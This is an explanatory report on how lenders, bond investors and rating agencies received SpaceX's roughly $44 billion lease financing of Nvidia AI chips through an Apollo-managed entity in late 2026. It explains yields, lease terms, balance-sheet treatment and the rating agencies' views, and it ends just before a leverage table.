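# How lenders and bond investors received SpaceX's $40 billion AI chip financing

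## The request, the borrower and how debt is priced

SpaceX, Elon Musk's American rocket and satellite company, set out in October 2026 to raise about $40 billion for Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. By 20 November investors had agreed to buy about $44 billion of debt to pay for them. SpaceX had at first sought bank loans and investment-grade debt, but by then the financing had become a lease, in which an entity managed by Apollo Global Management borrows the money, buys the chips and rents them to SpaceX. Apollo is an American investment firm with a large business in private credit, the lending that asset managers and insurers negotiate directly with borrowers instead of buying bonds in a public sale.

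Lenders rarely explain themselves in public, so their view of the risk has to be inferred from the yield they demanded, the amount they ordered, the protections they wrote into the contracts, and the prices at which they traded SpaceX's existing debt.

### The borrower

SpaceX became famous for its rockets, but they now bring in less money than any of its other businesses. The company flies its Falcon rockets for commercial customers, the US government and itself, and is still testing Starship, a larger reusable rocket not yet in commercial service. Starlink, which sells internet access through satellites that SpaceX launches, has been the company's main source of income.

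SpaceX gained its AI business in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In its *S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its June share sale, SpaceX argued that its reusable rockets and satellite factories could put AI computers into orbit quickly and cheaply. Its current AI business is on the ground and, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, makes money mainly by renting data-centre capacity to other developers, including Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI.

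SpaceX published its third-quarter results on 20 October, during the negotiations. The revenue figures below come from *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026), with one exception. The AI segment's figure for a year earlier comes from a newsletter piece, *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

| Business | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
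|---|---|---|
| AI (data-centre rental, Grok, the social network X, the coding tool Cursor) | $7.56 billion | up from $0.81 billion |
| Connectivity (mostly Starlink) | $5.25 billion | up 69% |
| Space (launches, government missions, Starship) | $1.77 billion | up 6% |

The company made a net profit of $4.4 billion in the quarter, after losing $541 million in the previous one. Operating profit, which excludes interest, tax and investment gains, was $2.79 billion, so about $1.6 billion of the net profit came from outside the operations of the three businesses. The profit also covers only one quarter. As KSL noted, the AI unit has had large operating losses, and SpaceX has cautioned that the unit needs sustained investment before it can turn a consistent profit.

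SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on capital investment in those three months, $5 billion more than its revenue. Gerut cites forecasts that annual capital investment will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028, and that the company's debt will reach $350 billion in 2029. Growth in Starlink subscriptions could not plausibly pay for that on its own.

SpaceX already had $38.4 billion of debt on 30 June, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the company's filings. It had sold its first investment-grade bonds that month, days after its record stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX kicks off its debut investment-grade bond sale*). Another $40 billion would roughly double its debt, if the chip financing counts as SpaceX's own.

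SpaceX had also financed chips before. State Street's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a fund document, covers a February 2026 transaction in which Apollo lent $3.5 billion towards a $5.4 billion purchase of GPUs. A fund under Valor Equity Partners, whose founder sits on SpaceX's board, leased those chips to SpaceX for five years. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX had $13.3 billion outstanding on its hardware leases from Valor at the end of June and $327 million of interest for the second quarter, or about 9.8% a year. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because the balance had been growing and the calculation uses the end-of-quarter figure. These deals showed that SpaceX could get financing for chips, but not whether it could get three times as much at a much lower rate.

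Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, called SpaceX "the in-betweener in the AI capex wars" ("capex" is capital spending), between mature companies like Google and Meta and startups like OpenAI and Anthropic. This position posed a difficulty for lenders. SpaceX's connectivity business, which includes Starlink, earned $2.37 billion of operating profit in the quarter and had years of subscriptions for lenders to examine, but the new money was for the AI business, which had the shortest record of any part of the company.

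### From the first report to the signed lease

The Financial Times broke the story on 6 October. As Cape Fear Advisors summarised the report, SpaceX was in talks to borrow roughly $10 billion in bank loans and $30 billion in investment-grade debt. Apollo was leading, and Pacific Investment Management Co. (Pimco), one of the world's largest bond investors, was considering a piece. The talks were at an early stage, with a close expected in 2027. In the event, the main steps took about two months:

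- 6 October: the Financial Times reports the talks.
- 22 October: DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread*, report price talk, the sellers' early guidance on yield, of about 8.3% for the lowest-rated part and 7.75% for a safer one.
- 25 October: Musk states that the deal has "closed", and Sinkewicz (2026), in *SpaceX secures $40B in financing for GPUs*, reports it the same day.
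- 26 October: SpaceX discloses a lease commitment from an Apollo-managed entity, the subject of Reuters' *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026).
- 18 November: the proposed size of the debt sale is $40.2 billion, with Apollo and the investment bank Goldman Sachs in line to lead it, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs and Apollo to Lead SpaceX's Proposed $40.2 Billion Financing* (2026).
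- 19 and 20 November: the sellers fix the price of the chip notes and announce a total of about $44 billion, the figure in Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026).
- 4 December: a larger number appears, up to $51.3 billion, in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026).

Musk's "closed" can mislead, because no one had yet fixed the interest rate. On 25 October, SpaceX had a binding commitment letter, signed the day before, and the master lease was due to close before the end of the year, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026), an automated summary of the filing. SpaceX had been promised the chips, but the terms still depended on what investors would charge.

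The $51.3 billion is the most the equipment could cost, and does not mean that investors lent another $7 billion after 20 November. SpaceX pays 15% of that up front, leaving about $43.6 billion to finance, according to Second Order by TKN. That is close to the amount of notes sold in November. The increase in borrowing came earlier, between the $40.2 billion proposed on 18 November and the $44 billion sold two days later.

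### Who buys corporate debt, and why the rating matters

Most of the money that companies borrow in the bond market comes from insurers, pension funds and bond funds, which invest on behalf of others. Bonds suit life insurers because they owe policyholders fixed payments for decades and want fixed payments coming in to match. Apollo owns a large life insurer, Athene. Banks also lend to companies, usually for shorter periods and at rates that move with a short-term benchmark.

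Most of these institutions also look at a borrower's credit rating, rather than relying only on their own judgement. A credit rating is an agency's graded opinion of how likely a debt is to be repaid in full and on time. S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA down to D, for default, and Moody's uses a parallel one starting at Aaa. Debt rated BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) or higher is investment grade, and anything lower is high-yield debt, or "junk".

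Bonds rated just above and just below the line between investment grade and junk differ only modestly in risk, but far fewer investors can readily buy those below it. Many funds have rules that forbid or cap holdings of junk bonds, and insurance regulators make insurers hold more capital against lower-rated bonds, which makes them more expensive to own. The American junk bond market is also several times smaller than the investment-grade one. A company that wants to borrow $30 billion at once therefore has a strong reason to stay above the line, besides the interest it saves.

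In early October, SpaceX was rated BBB by S&P, Baa1 by Moody's and BBB+ by Fitch, one or two steps above the lowest investment grade. Those ratings apply to SpaceX's own obligations and do not automatically extend to debt that a separate entity owes, even when that entity uses SpaceX's rent to service the debt.

### Yield, spread and ranking

The yield on a bond is the yearly return an investor earns by buying at today's price and holding to maturity, provided the borrower pays everything it owes. Take a five-year bond that pays $6 of interest every year and repays $100 at the end. An investor who buys it for $100 earns 6%. If buyers grow nervous and will pay only $92, a new investor collects the same $6 a year plus an $8 gain at the end, and the yield is about 8%. Price and yield move in opposite directions. New debt has no earlier market price, so the sellers adjust the interest rate until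 enough investors will pay roughly face value.

Part of any yield doesn't depend on the borrower, because investors could lend to the US government instead, with almost no risk of default, and a company has to offer a higher yield than that. The spread is the company's yield minus the yield on US Treasury debt of similar length. If five-year Treasuries yield 4% and a company's five-year bond yields 8%, the spread is 4 percentage points, or 400 basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point.

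The distinction matters for SpaceX because most press reports on the chip financing give yields. Hoffman (2026), in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt*, compares the yield of up to 8.75% on the most expensive slice of the new borrowing with the 6.65% SpaceX paid on the most expensive piece of its June bonds. Some of that gap of up to 2.1 percentage points could come from a change in Treasury yields between June and October. The two debts are also of different kinds, since the June bonds are SpaceX's own unsecured debt. Comparing yields therefore can't show how much of the gap reflects a change in investors' view of SpaceX.

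A large financing is usually divided into slices, called tranches, each with its own maturity, price and repayment priority. Senior lenders are repaid before subordinated lenders, who therefore take the first losses. Suppose a borrower owes $80 to senior lenders and $20 to subordinated lenders, then defaults. If its assets sell for $70, the senior lenders recover 87.5% of what they are owed and the subordinated lenders get nothing. If the assets sell for $90, the senior lenders are repaid in full and the subordinated lenders recover half. Because losses on loans to the same borrower can differ this much, a single yield for "the SpaceX deal" is ambiguous unless the tranche is specified.

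### What a spread implies about default

There is a rough rule for turning a spread into a statement about risk:

*spread ≈ (chance of default per year × share of the money lost in a default) + pay for illiquidity and uncertainty*

The product in brackets is the loss a lender should expect in an average year. Suppose the spread is 4 percentage points and lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, the figure traders conventionally assume for unsecured corporate bonds. If the spread compensates lenders only for expected default losses, the yearly chance of default is 4% divided by the 60% they lose, or about 6.7%. If a lender spreads $100 evenly over many such loans, about $6.70 defaults each year and the lender loses 60% of that, or $4, which equals the extra $4 earned over Treasuries.

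A 6.7% annual chance of default compounds to 29% over five years, which is far too high for a typical investment-grade company. In the rating agencies' long-run records, only one or two in a hundred BBB-rated borrowers default within five years. Corporate bonds generally pay more than their default record seems to justify, a pattern economists call the credit spread puzzle. The explanation must lie in the last term of the rule. Lenders want compensation for holding debt they cannot easily sell, for the chance that their estimates are wrong, and for the fact that defaults cluster in bad times, when losses hurt most.

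So at that recovery rate, a 4-point spread implies a default risk of at most 6.7% a year. If one of the four points compensates for illiquidity, the figure falls to 5%. The recovery assumption matters as much. If lenders recovered 70%, the original 4 points would imply a default risk of over 13% a year, and if they recovered nothing, only 4%. Recovery is hard to guess for debt backed by computer chips, because nobody knows what a used GPU will sell for in 2030.

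Investors bought about $44 billion of the chip notes, up from the $40.2 billion first offered, and Apollo and Goldman Sachs attributed the increase to strong demand. Yet the lease that supports the notes carries an average rate of about 8.28%, a level more usual for companies rated below investment grade. Strong demand is compatible with a high rate, since almost any debt will find buyers at a high enough yield. The reception is hard to interpret because it is unclear why investors wanted such a high yield. The rate reflects very poorly on SpaceX's credit if they feared the company would stop paying its rent, but much less can be inferred about SpaceX if they mainly wanted compensation for holding an enormous amount of a new and hard-to-sell kind of debt.

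## What the filings and deal announcements show

The buyers of the chip notes lent to a special-purpose vehicle, not to SpaceX. The vehicle is a separate legal entity that exists to own particular assets and owe the debt that paid for them, and its main income is the rent SpaceX pays on the chips. How much of SpaceX's credit risk the investors took on therefore depends on the lease's terms for when the rent starts, what could excuse SpaceX from paying it, and who loses if the chips turn out to be worth little.

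SpaceX described the commitment letter in its filing of 26 October. It signed the master lease on 1 December and described it in a filing of 4 December. The terms changed between the letter and the lease, mostly in the lenders' favour.

### How the money moves

The master lease sets the general terms, and each batch of equipment then gets its own schedule with its own start date. Put together from the December terms, as Second Order by TKN set them out, and the sellers' November announcement, the sequence runs like this:

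1. The entity sells senior and subordinated notes to investors.
2. SpaceX pays the entity 15% of a batch's cost as "initial rent", before the entity buys the batch.
3. The entity buys the equipment, which consists of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips and the hardware that goes with them. The equipment goes to data centres that SpaceX selects, with deliveries expected in the first half of 2027.
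4. On delivery the schedule starts, and SpaceX pays rent every quarter for about five years.
5. The entity uses the rent to pay the noteholders, senior before subordinated.
6. Once SpaceX has paid everything, it can buy the equipment for a nominal sum.

The quarterly rent is one-nineteenth of the batch's financed cost, plus interest at an average of about 8.28% a year. If a batch costs $1 billion, SpaceX pays $150 million up front and the notes cover the other $850 million. SpaceX then repays $44.7 million of principal each quarter. Interest for the first quarter is $17.6 million, making the first payment about $62 million. The last payment is about $46 million, because interest falls as the balance is repaid. Total interest over the 19 quarters is about $176 million.

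Second Order by TKN estimates that rent for the whole fleet will be close to $3.2 billion a quarter once every batch is running, before power, buildings and staff. That is about 42% of the revenue SpaceX's AI segment earned in the third quarter of 2026. *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* (Faisal, 2026) cites estimates of $12.5 billion for the first full year and roughly $9 billion of interest over the life of the lease, and both follow from the same formula.

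These notes repay their principal gradually, unlike an ordinary corporate bond, so investors' exposure falls every quarter. According to InternetUA's *Чи полетять чипи Nvidia в космос* (2026), a Ukrainian article relaying a report by Ars Technica, the investment-grade notes mature in 2032 but investors get their principal back in under four years. Repayment over nineteen quarters takes four and three-quarter years, so "under four years" is probably an average. With equal instalments, the average dollar of principal comes back about two and a half years after the schedule starts, or roughly three years after the November sale.

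### What changed between October and December

| Term | Commitment letter (filed 26 October) | Signed lease (filed 4 December) |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's payment before purchase | None | 15% of each batch, up to about $7.7 billion in all |
| Principal repaid each quarter | One-twentieth of financed cost | One-nineteenth of financed cost |
| Length of each schedule | 5 to 5¼ years | About 5 years |
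| Total principal | About $40 billion | About $43.6 billion |
| Interest rate | Still open | About 8.28% on average |

The 15% payment is the change that matters most to lenders. Under the October terms, the entity would apparently have financed the full price of the chips, and SpaceX's first quarterly payment, due in advance, would have reduced the balance by 5%. Under the December terms, the debt never exceeds 85% of the price. If SpaceX defaulted immediately after delivery, the entity could resell the chips at a 15% loss and still repay the principal, excluding interest and selling costs. After two years of rent, the debt would be about 49% of the chips' original price.

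Apollo had taken less of this kind of risk in the February 2026 deal with Valor that State Street documented, lending only 65% of the price of the chips. The chip notes start with a smaller cushion, although the subordinated notes give the senior notes extra protection.

Second Order by TKN interprets the new payment as a sign that the lessor wanted more cash sooner. That is plausible, but SpaceX could equally have offered the money to get a better rating or a lower rate. Either way, the final package was safer for lenders than the one SpaceX announced in October, and investors still required a rate above 8%.

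### What SpaceX owes

SpaceX signed the lease itself, so it owes the rent directly and no separate guarantee of the rent is needed. In some deals of this type, investors have a claim only on the assets of the financing entity. Here the entity has recourse to SpaceX, so it can claim unpaid rent from the company as well as take back the chips. The noteholders benefit from that claim through the entity, but SpaceX did not issue the notes. None of the published accounts mentions a SpaceX guarantee of the notes. Such a guarantee would matter mainly before delivery, when the notes have been issued but the quarterly rent has not begun.

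*Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) describes the contract as a "hell-or-high-water" lease, a trade term for a lease in which the user must keep paying whatever happens to the equipment. InternetUA likewise reports that SpaceX cannot get out of paying the rent under any circumstances, and that the rating agencies gave this as one reason for their ratings. SpaceX would still have to pay if the chips broke, if a newer generation made them obsolete, or if the customers renting them left.

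This clause narrows the risks that the high yield could be compensating for. A fall in the price of computing power doesn't reduce the rent, so it can hurt noteholders only by making SpaceX less able to pay or by lowering what the chips would sell for after a default. The clause doesn't protect noteholders if SpaceX runs out of money, so investors who studied the lease were still judging SpaceX's credit, even though they had lent to an entity that Apollo manages.

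SpaceX can leave early only by paying the outstanding balance plus a "make-whole" amount, which compensates investors for lost interest. It would therefore gain little by cancelling if chip prices collapsed.

The entity owns the chips during the lease, but the nominal buyout suggests that SpaceX holds their residual value, which is what they are worth when the lease ends. If SpaceX pays all its rent, it can take the chips for almost nothing and keep any remaining value. The entity is exposed to resale prices only if SpaceX stops paying. Faisal, by contrast, infers that Apollo's vehicle holds the residual value.

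The buyout could also affect how much noteholders recover in a bankruptcy. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the commercial law that US states have adopted, a lease generally counts as a secured loan if the user cannot cancel it and can buy the goods at the end for a nominal price. This lease appears to fit that description. A bankrupt company must either keep up a true lease in full or return the equipment, but if the lease counts as a secured loan, a court can let the company keep the equipment and limit the lender's secured claim to what the equipment is worth. The rest becomes an unsecured claim, which might recover much less, so noteholders could depend more on the price of used chips.

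Rent on a batch begins with its schedule, so late delivery postpones SpaceX's payments. Second Order by TKN points out that it does not reduce the obligation. But interest on the notes normally runs from the day investors hand over their money, so a delay would leave the entity owing interest with no quarterly rent coming in. Deals like this often address the problem by setting aside cash for interest or by drawing the investors' money in stages. The final debt documents are not public, so it is unclear who would bear the cost here.

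Delays are a real possibility. Second Order by TKN cites a Taipei Times report of 6 December that Nvidia was re-evaluating some shipments in Taiwan for compliance with US rules. SpaceX also needs enough powered space for the chips. It had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity installed on 30 September, up from 0.6 a year earlier, but has not named the sites for the new equipment. According to secwatch.observer's summary of the October filing, schedules start when the chips reach the data centres. If delivery alone is enough to start them, SpaceX would owe rent on any chips delivered before it had the power to run them.

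### Whether SpaceX may launch the chips into orbit

SpaceX wants to build data centres in space, and its lenders apparently worried that it might launch the chips that serve as their collateral. *SpaceX Lenders Horrified at Elon's Genius Idea* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the lenders tried to prevent this because they would regard any chip in orbit as lost. An earlier proposal for the debt included language that would have let them legally challenge such a launch.

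It is unknown whether that language survived. Morales and InternetUA both report the lenders' concern, but neither confirms a final restriction. Their accounts probably aren't independent, since InternetUA's comes from Ars Technica and both seem to go back to the same reporting.

SpaceX's intentions are better documented. In their November announcement, Apollo and Goldman Sachs said the chips were for SpaceX's "terrestrial compute buildout", according to Reuters. InternetUA reports that Moody's expects the chips to operate in US data centres, most of which SpaceX owns and controls. But if the final documents contain no covenant (a contractual promise that lenders can enforce) about the chips' location, SpaceX could in principle put them elsewhere.

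The practical risk seems small for this equipment. SpaceX would owe the same rent on a chip in orbit, so the location would matter only after a default, and the lease lasts just five years. Still, the lenders' concern about where the chips were is evidence that they did not regard SpaceX's promise to pay as sufficient on its own.

### Why the reported sizes differ

Most of the published figures describe different parts of the same financing, or the same part at different dates.

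| Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion, or $32.1 billion | 19 November | The part of the chip notes sold to large investors that day |
| $40 billion | 6 October | The loans and investment-grade debt SpaceX was seeking |
| $40 billion | 26 October | The principal SpaceX expected to repay through the lease |
| $40.2 billion | 18 November | The proposed size of the debt sale |
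| $43 billion | Late November | The debt package in several press reports, probably $43.6 billion rounded down |
| $44 billion | 20 November | All the senior and subordinated notes, in the sellers' announcement |
| $47 billion | Autumn 2026 | A press figure that matches no amount in the filings or the announcement |
| Up to $51.3 billion | 4 December | The most the equipment can cost, including the 15% SpaceX pays itself |

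The $44 billion of notes is almost certainly the $43.6 billion financed under the lease, rounded up. The December ceiling is $11.3 billion above October's $40 billion, but $7.7 billion of that increase is SpaceX's own initial payment and only about $3.6 billion is extra borrowing. If the entity buys less equipment than the maximum, the initial rent and later payments fall in proportion.

The $32.1 billion bond sale was part of the same financing, although EconoTimes described it on 4 December as a separate sale backed by Nvidia systems. InternetUA includes a sale of more than $30 billion in the package, which it calls Project Saturn. The largest tranche was $25 billion of investment-grade notes backed by SpaceX's lease payments. The remaining $7 billion or so of the sale was in other notes, probably including the subordinated ones. About $12 billion of the total financing was outside that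 day's sale.

InternetUA reports that investors had committed more than $19 billion before 19 November. Adding this to the $32.1 billion would give over $51 billion, well above the amount of notes, so the $32.1 billion must include at least $7 billion of the early commitments. It is a coincidence that the total is close to the $51.3 billion equipment ceiling.

Notes most likely replaced the $10 billion of bank loans in the original request. The loans were no longer a separate item by 26 October, when SpaceX described in a filing one lease covering all of the roughly $40 billion. On 20 November, Apollo and Goldman Sachs described the whole $44 billion as notes. Banks may have taken some of the $12 billion outside the 19 November sale, which is close to the size of the planned loans, but the early commitments explain that amount at least as well. Wilkins described the lenders as banks, but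 this is weak evidence that the loans survived, since the named buyers are mostly asset managers.

The disappearance of the loans is weak evidence of how lenders and bond investors received the financing. Banks may have been reluctant to lend, or SpaceX and Apollo may have preferred five-year fixed-rate debt to floating-rate loans.

### Whether the debt stays off SpaceX's balance sheet

Bloomberg reported that the proposed structure would keep the liabilities off SpaceX's balance sheet, according to EconoTimes. InternetUA also says the special-purpose vehicle was meant to do this, and adds that SpaceX wanted to protect its investment-grade rating. But SpaceX called the contract a "master finance lease" in an announcement relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX lands $40 billion GPU lease* (2026). A finance lease puts a liability on the balance sheet of the company using the asset.

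Under US accounting rules, a lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five tests. SpaceX's lease seems to meet at least two easily. One is whether the user has an option to buy the asset and is reasonably certain to exercise it, and a nominal price makes that close to certain. Another is whether the present value of the payments covers substantially all of the asset's value. Here the initial rent and the financed rent together repay the asset's entire purchase price with interest.

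SpaceX would gain little even if it could avoid the finance lease label, because listed companies now have to record a liability for nearly every lease longer than a year. Before 2019, American companies could keep many operating leases off their balance sheets. The label now mostly affects how the cost appears in the profit and loss account.

The timing is where the off-balance-sheet claim has some truth. A company records a lease liability on the day the asset becomes available for it to use, not the day it signs the contract. Take the $1 billion batch again:

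- **Before delivery**, SpaceX records no lease liability. If it has paid the $150 million of initial rent, it shows that as a prepayment, which is an asset. It should also describe a commitment this large in the notes to its accounts.
- **On delivery**, SpaceX records a liability of about $850 million, the present value of the remaining rent. Against it, SpaceX records an asset of about $1 billion for the right to use the chips.
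- **During the lease**, the liability falls with each repayment of principal. SpaceX reports the interest as an expense and also writes down the value of the chips.

The entity records the notes as debt in its own accounts when it issues them. After delivery, it would normally record the rent SpaceX owes, rather than the chips, as its main asset. The notes can therefore stay off SpaceX's balance sheet while a lease liability of almost the same size appears on it. This is probably the best way to reconcile Bloomberg's report with SpaceX's description.

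SpaceX has not yet confirmed this treatment, and Second Order by TKN notes that the December filing does not specify how the company will book the lease. SpaceX filed it under the heading for new direct financial obligations or off-balance-sheet arrangements, which covers both possibilities. The annual report should give more detail, but its balance sheet for the end of 2026 should contain little or none of the liability because it will predate the first expected deliveries.

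SpaceX's past treatment of a similar lease suggests that it will record this one as a liability. In *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year*, Pau and Weinberg reported from a confidential version of SpaceX's prospectus that its debt rose from $14 billion to about $23 billion during 2025, and that much of the debt was tied to a lease with Valor for AI equipment. If SpaceX does the same again and deliveries arrive on time, its balance sheet in mid-2027 should include a new liability of somewhat under $43.6 billion.

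## What the credit rating agencies judged

The vehicle that Apollo manages owes the debt on the chip notes but repays it with SpaceX's rent, so both SpaceX's company rating and the notes' own rating matter. The notes can be rated higher than SpaceX if noteholders have protections that the company's ordinary creditors lack.

On 18 June, Moody's rated SpaceX itself Baa1, Fitch BBB+ and S&P BBB, according to Reuters' *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies*. All three gave a stable outlook, meaning they did not expect to change the rating in the next year or two. Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Falls 3% Despite Fitch Holding Rating After $40B GPU Lease*, reports that Fitch left its rating unchanged on 28 October, two days after SpaceX disclosed the lease commitment. There are no reports of a change at Moody's or S&P. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and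 What Is Still Waiting*, still described SpaceX as investment grade at all three agencies on 5 December, which rules out a fall to junk by then but not a cut of one step on the scale by Moody's or S&P.

### Whether the chip notes have a single-A rating

The rating of the chip notes is less clear. *SpaceX發行320億債券* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, divides the sale of 19 November into three tranches, the largest being about $25.2 billion of "A3" notes. A3 is Moody's lowest single-A grade, one notch above SpaceX's Baa1, but it is also a standard name for the third class of senior notes in a deal that has classes A1 and A2. The newspaper seems to use it in the second sense, so the label alone doesn't show that the notes are rated single-A.

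Moody's probably assessed the financing. InternetUA's article on the deal includes Moody's view of where the chips will operate and describes the $25 billion tranche as investment grade. A single-A rating for that tranche is plausible, but subordinated notes normally get a lower rating, so that rating would not apply to the whole $44 billion.

### How the notes could be safer than SpaceX

The agencies cited SpaceX's unconditional promise to pay the rent. That promise could make the notes as safe as SpaceX's own debt, but no safer, because it depends on SpaceX's ability to pay. A rating higher than SpaceX's own would require something that protects noteholders if SpaceX stops paying.

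The noteholders' obvious protection is their claim on the chips. Suppose SpaceX has a 2% chance of defaulting within five years. If its unsecured creditors would lose 60% of their money in a default, their expected loss is 1.2%. If noteholders could sell the chips and lose only 25%, their expected loss is 0.5%. Moody's ratings reflect both the chance of default and how much creditors would lose, so good collateral can raise them. S&P and Fitch give more weight to the chance of default, at least for investment-grade companies. They also consider whether payments would arrive on time. Selling tens of billions of dollars of used chips could take months, so a financing vehicle would need a cash reserve to keep paying interest in the meantime.

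SpaceX's 15% payment means the collateral can lose some value before it is worth less than the debt. Sing Tao Daily reports that the deal documents list the equipment at about $47.3 billion, which explains the $47 billion figure in some press reports. The $40.2 billion of debt proposed on 18 November is 85% of that amount, so SpaceX's contribution was probably part of the deal before investors bought the notes.

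Rent payments also protect noteholders as the chips age, because each year's rent repays principal equal to about 18% of the chips' original price. Noteholders stay covered if the chips' resale value drops by up to 15% at first and then falls no faster than the principal is repaid. KBRA (2026), a smaller American rating agency, argues that the main question for used AI chips is whether customers would still pay an attractive price for the capacity, since a chip can work perfectly and earn very little.

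Airlines have long borrowed in a similar way. Notes secured on aircraft are often rated higher than the airline, partly because a bankrupt airline usually keeps paying for the planes it needs. In bankruptcy, SpaceX might likewise keep paying for chips that earned more than their rent. But US bankruptcy law lets aircraft lenders repossess quickly, a right chip lenders don't have, and aircraft hold their value much longer than chips do.

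Holders of the senior notes are paid before holders of the subordinated notes. How much this protects them depends on how many of the notes are subordinated, which the published figures do not show. Sing Tao Daily says the package includes senior secured loans, whereas Apollo and Goldman Sachs described all $44 billion as notes. If those loans exist and rank ahead of the notes, the senior notes are less protected than the word "senior" suggests.

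A stronger company can also promise to pay if the user of the chips does not. Miller (2026), in *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players*, describes a $36 billion financing of chips for Anthropic that Broadcom, a large chipmaker, backstopped. KBRA (2026) gave a BBB rating to $14 billion of notes for a Michigan data centre whose rent Oracle guarantees. In the February deal between Valor and Apollo, SpaceX itself was the guarantor. State Street describes SpaceX's guarantee as supporting the "Investment Grade profile" of the deal's notes, which were privately rated. That rating relied on SpaceX's credit even though Valor's investors had put up 35% of the price of the chips and would take the first losses.

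The reporting connects only one of these protections, the collateral, to an agency's view, and the connection is indirect. Moody's expects the chips to stay in American data centres, which would matter to anyone trying to repossess them. In the reporting, no agency credits outside support. If the senior notes are rated single-A, that most likely reflects SpaceX's own rating plus a modest allowance for collateral and early repayment. A cut to SpaceX's rating would then probably lower the notes' rating too.

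### Why SpaceX qualified as investment grade

Moody's rated SpaceX with its method for telecommunications companies, because Starlink brought in most of the revenue and earnings, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It regarded the AI buildout as the main limit on the rating because the buildout needed huge amounts of capital, had unpredictable returns, and would keep free cash flow (operating cash left after capital investment) negative. Euronews (2026) adds that Moody's saw a governance risk in Musk's voting control, which weakens the board and leaves the company dependent on one person. In SpaceX's favour, Moody's expected strong growth through 2028, mainly from Starlink's 12 million subscribers, and pointed to $75 billion of computing contracts with Anthropic and Google.

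Part of the reason for treating SpaceX as a telecoms company has since weakened. In the third quarter AI brought in 52% of revenue and connectivity 36%. Connectivity still made most of the operating profit, so the telecoms method remains defensible, but the leased chips will make AI a larger part of the business.

Fitch emphasised that SpaceX leads in rocket launches and is difficult to compete with, and that it has recurring revenue from satellite services and fast-growing income from AI computing. According to GMT8 Press' *SpaceX receives an investment-grade rating of BBB+ from Fitch Ratings* (2026), the outlook was stable because Fitch expected earnings growth to keep leverage within or below a target of 2 to 3 times. Leverage here is debt divided by EBITDA, a year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

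S&P was the most cautious of the three. Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) quotes its analysts on the "elevated execution and financial risks" in the AI buildout. They expected free cash flow to stay negative through 2029. Advisor Perspectives (2026), republishing a Bloomberg article, reports that S&P forecast $132 billion of debt in 2028, up from almost nothing after adjusting for cash and leases. But S&P expected leverage to peak at only 1.2 times that year and stay below 2 times through 2029, according to Eastmoney's *标普授予SpaceX“BBB”信用评级* (2026).

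Those two forecasts imply enormous earnings growth, so the low leverage forecast depends mostly on the AI business succeeding. If both use the same measure of debt, S&P was expecting EBITDA of about $110 billion in 2028. If the $132 billion is before subtracting cash, and SpaceX holds $25 billion in cash, the implied figure is still about $89 billion. In mid-2026, SpaceX's EBITDA was running at an annual rate of between $10 billion and $14 billion.

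### Spending that SpaceX can stop

The agencies judged that SpaceX could stop building if its investment in growth did not succeed. All three described the negative cash flow as a choice to make that investment, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Fitch expected SpaceX to postpone discretionary spending if it had trouble raising money, and S&P classed as discretionary about half of the $495 billion in capital spending it expected from 2026 through 2028.

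SpaceX also supported the ratings by promising to hold at least $25 billion of cash and to issue shares if leverage approached 3 times. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it aimed to keep an investment-grade rating, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). The promise to issue shares is valuable while investors want them. In June the company was worth about $2 trillion, so it could have raised $40 billion by selling new shares equal to about 2% of its value. In a slump, when creditors would most need the money, SpaceX would have to sell many more shares to raise the same amount.

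The lease reduces the flexibility that the ratings depend on. Before signing it, SpaceX could have bought fewer chips if demand for computing fell. Now it has to pay rent on whatever equipment the lessor buys under the lease. The rent will be about $12.5 billion in the first full year, which is more than the lower estimate of SpaceX's current annual EBITDA.

The lease has a smaller effect on SpaceX's total flexibility to cut spending. The equipment can cost up to $51.3 billion, about a tenth of the spending S&P expected. Even if all of it came from the discretionary half, it would use up about a fifth of the spending SpaceX could cut, leaving almost $200 billion, less whatever the company has already spent in 2026. Several more leases of this size would undermine the argument that SpaceX can simply slow its spending.

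Fitch said it left the rating unchanged in October because the lease pays for computing capacity that was already in its forecast. This is a good answer to the worry that SpaceX had enlarged its plans, but it doesn't fully address the loss of flexibility. Planned and committed purchases look the same in a forecast where everything goes well, but if things go badly, SpaceX can cut only the planned ones.

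S&P counts lease liabilities as debt, and Fitch assessed the lease at about $40 billion. If the lease structure helped SpaceX keep its investment-grade rating, it probably didn't do so by hiding the debt.

### SpaceX's leverage, from eight times to zero

Cape Fear Advisors calculated in October that borrowing $40 billion would raise SpaceX's leverage, its debt divided by EBITDA, from 3.92 to 8.00. Debt would rise from $38.4 billion, the level on 30 June, to $78.4 billion. The ratios imply EBITDA of about $9.8 billion, which the newsletter took from S&P's figures. It repeated the calculation with EBITDA of about $14 billion, apparently second-quarter earnings multiplied by four.

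The table extends the calculation to the signed lease, and then subtracts cash.

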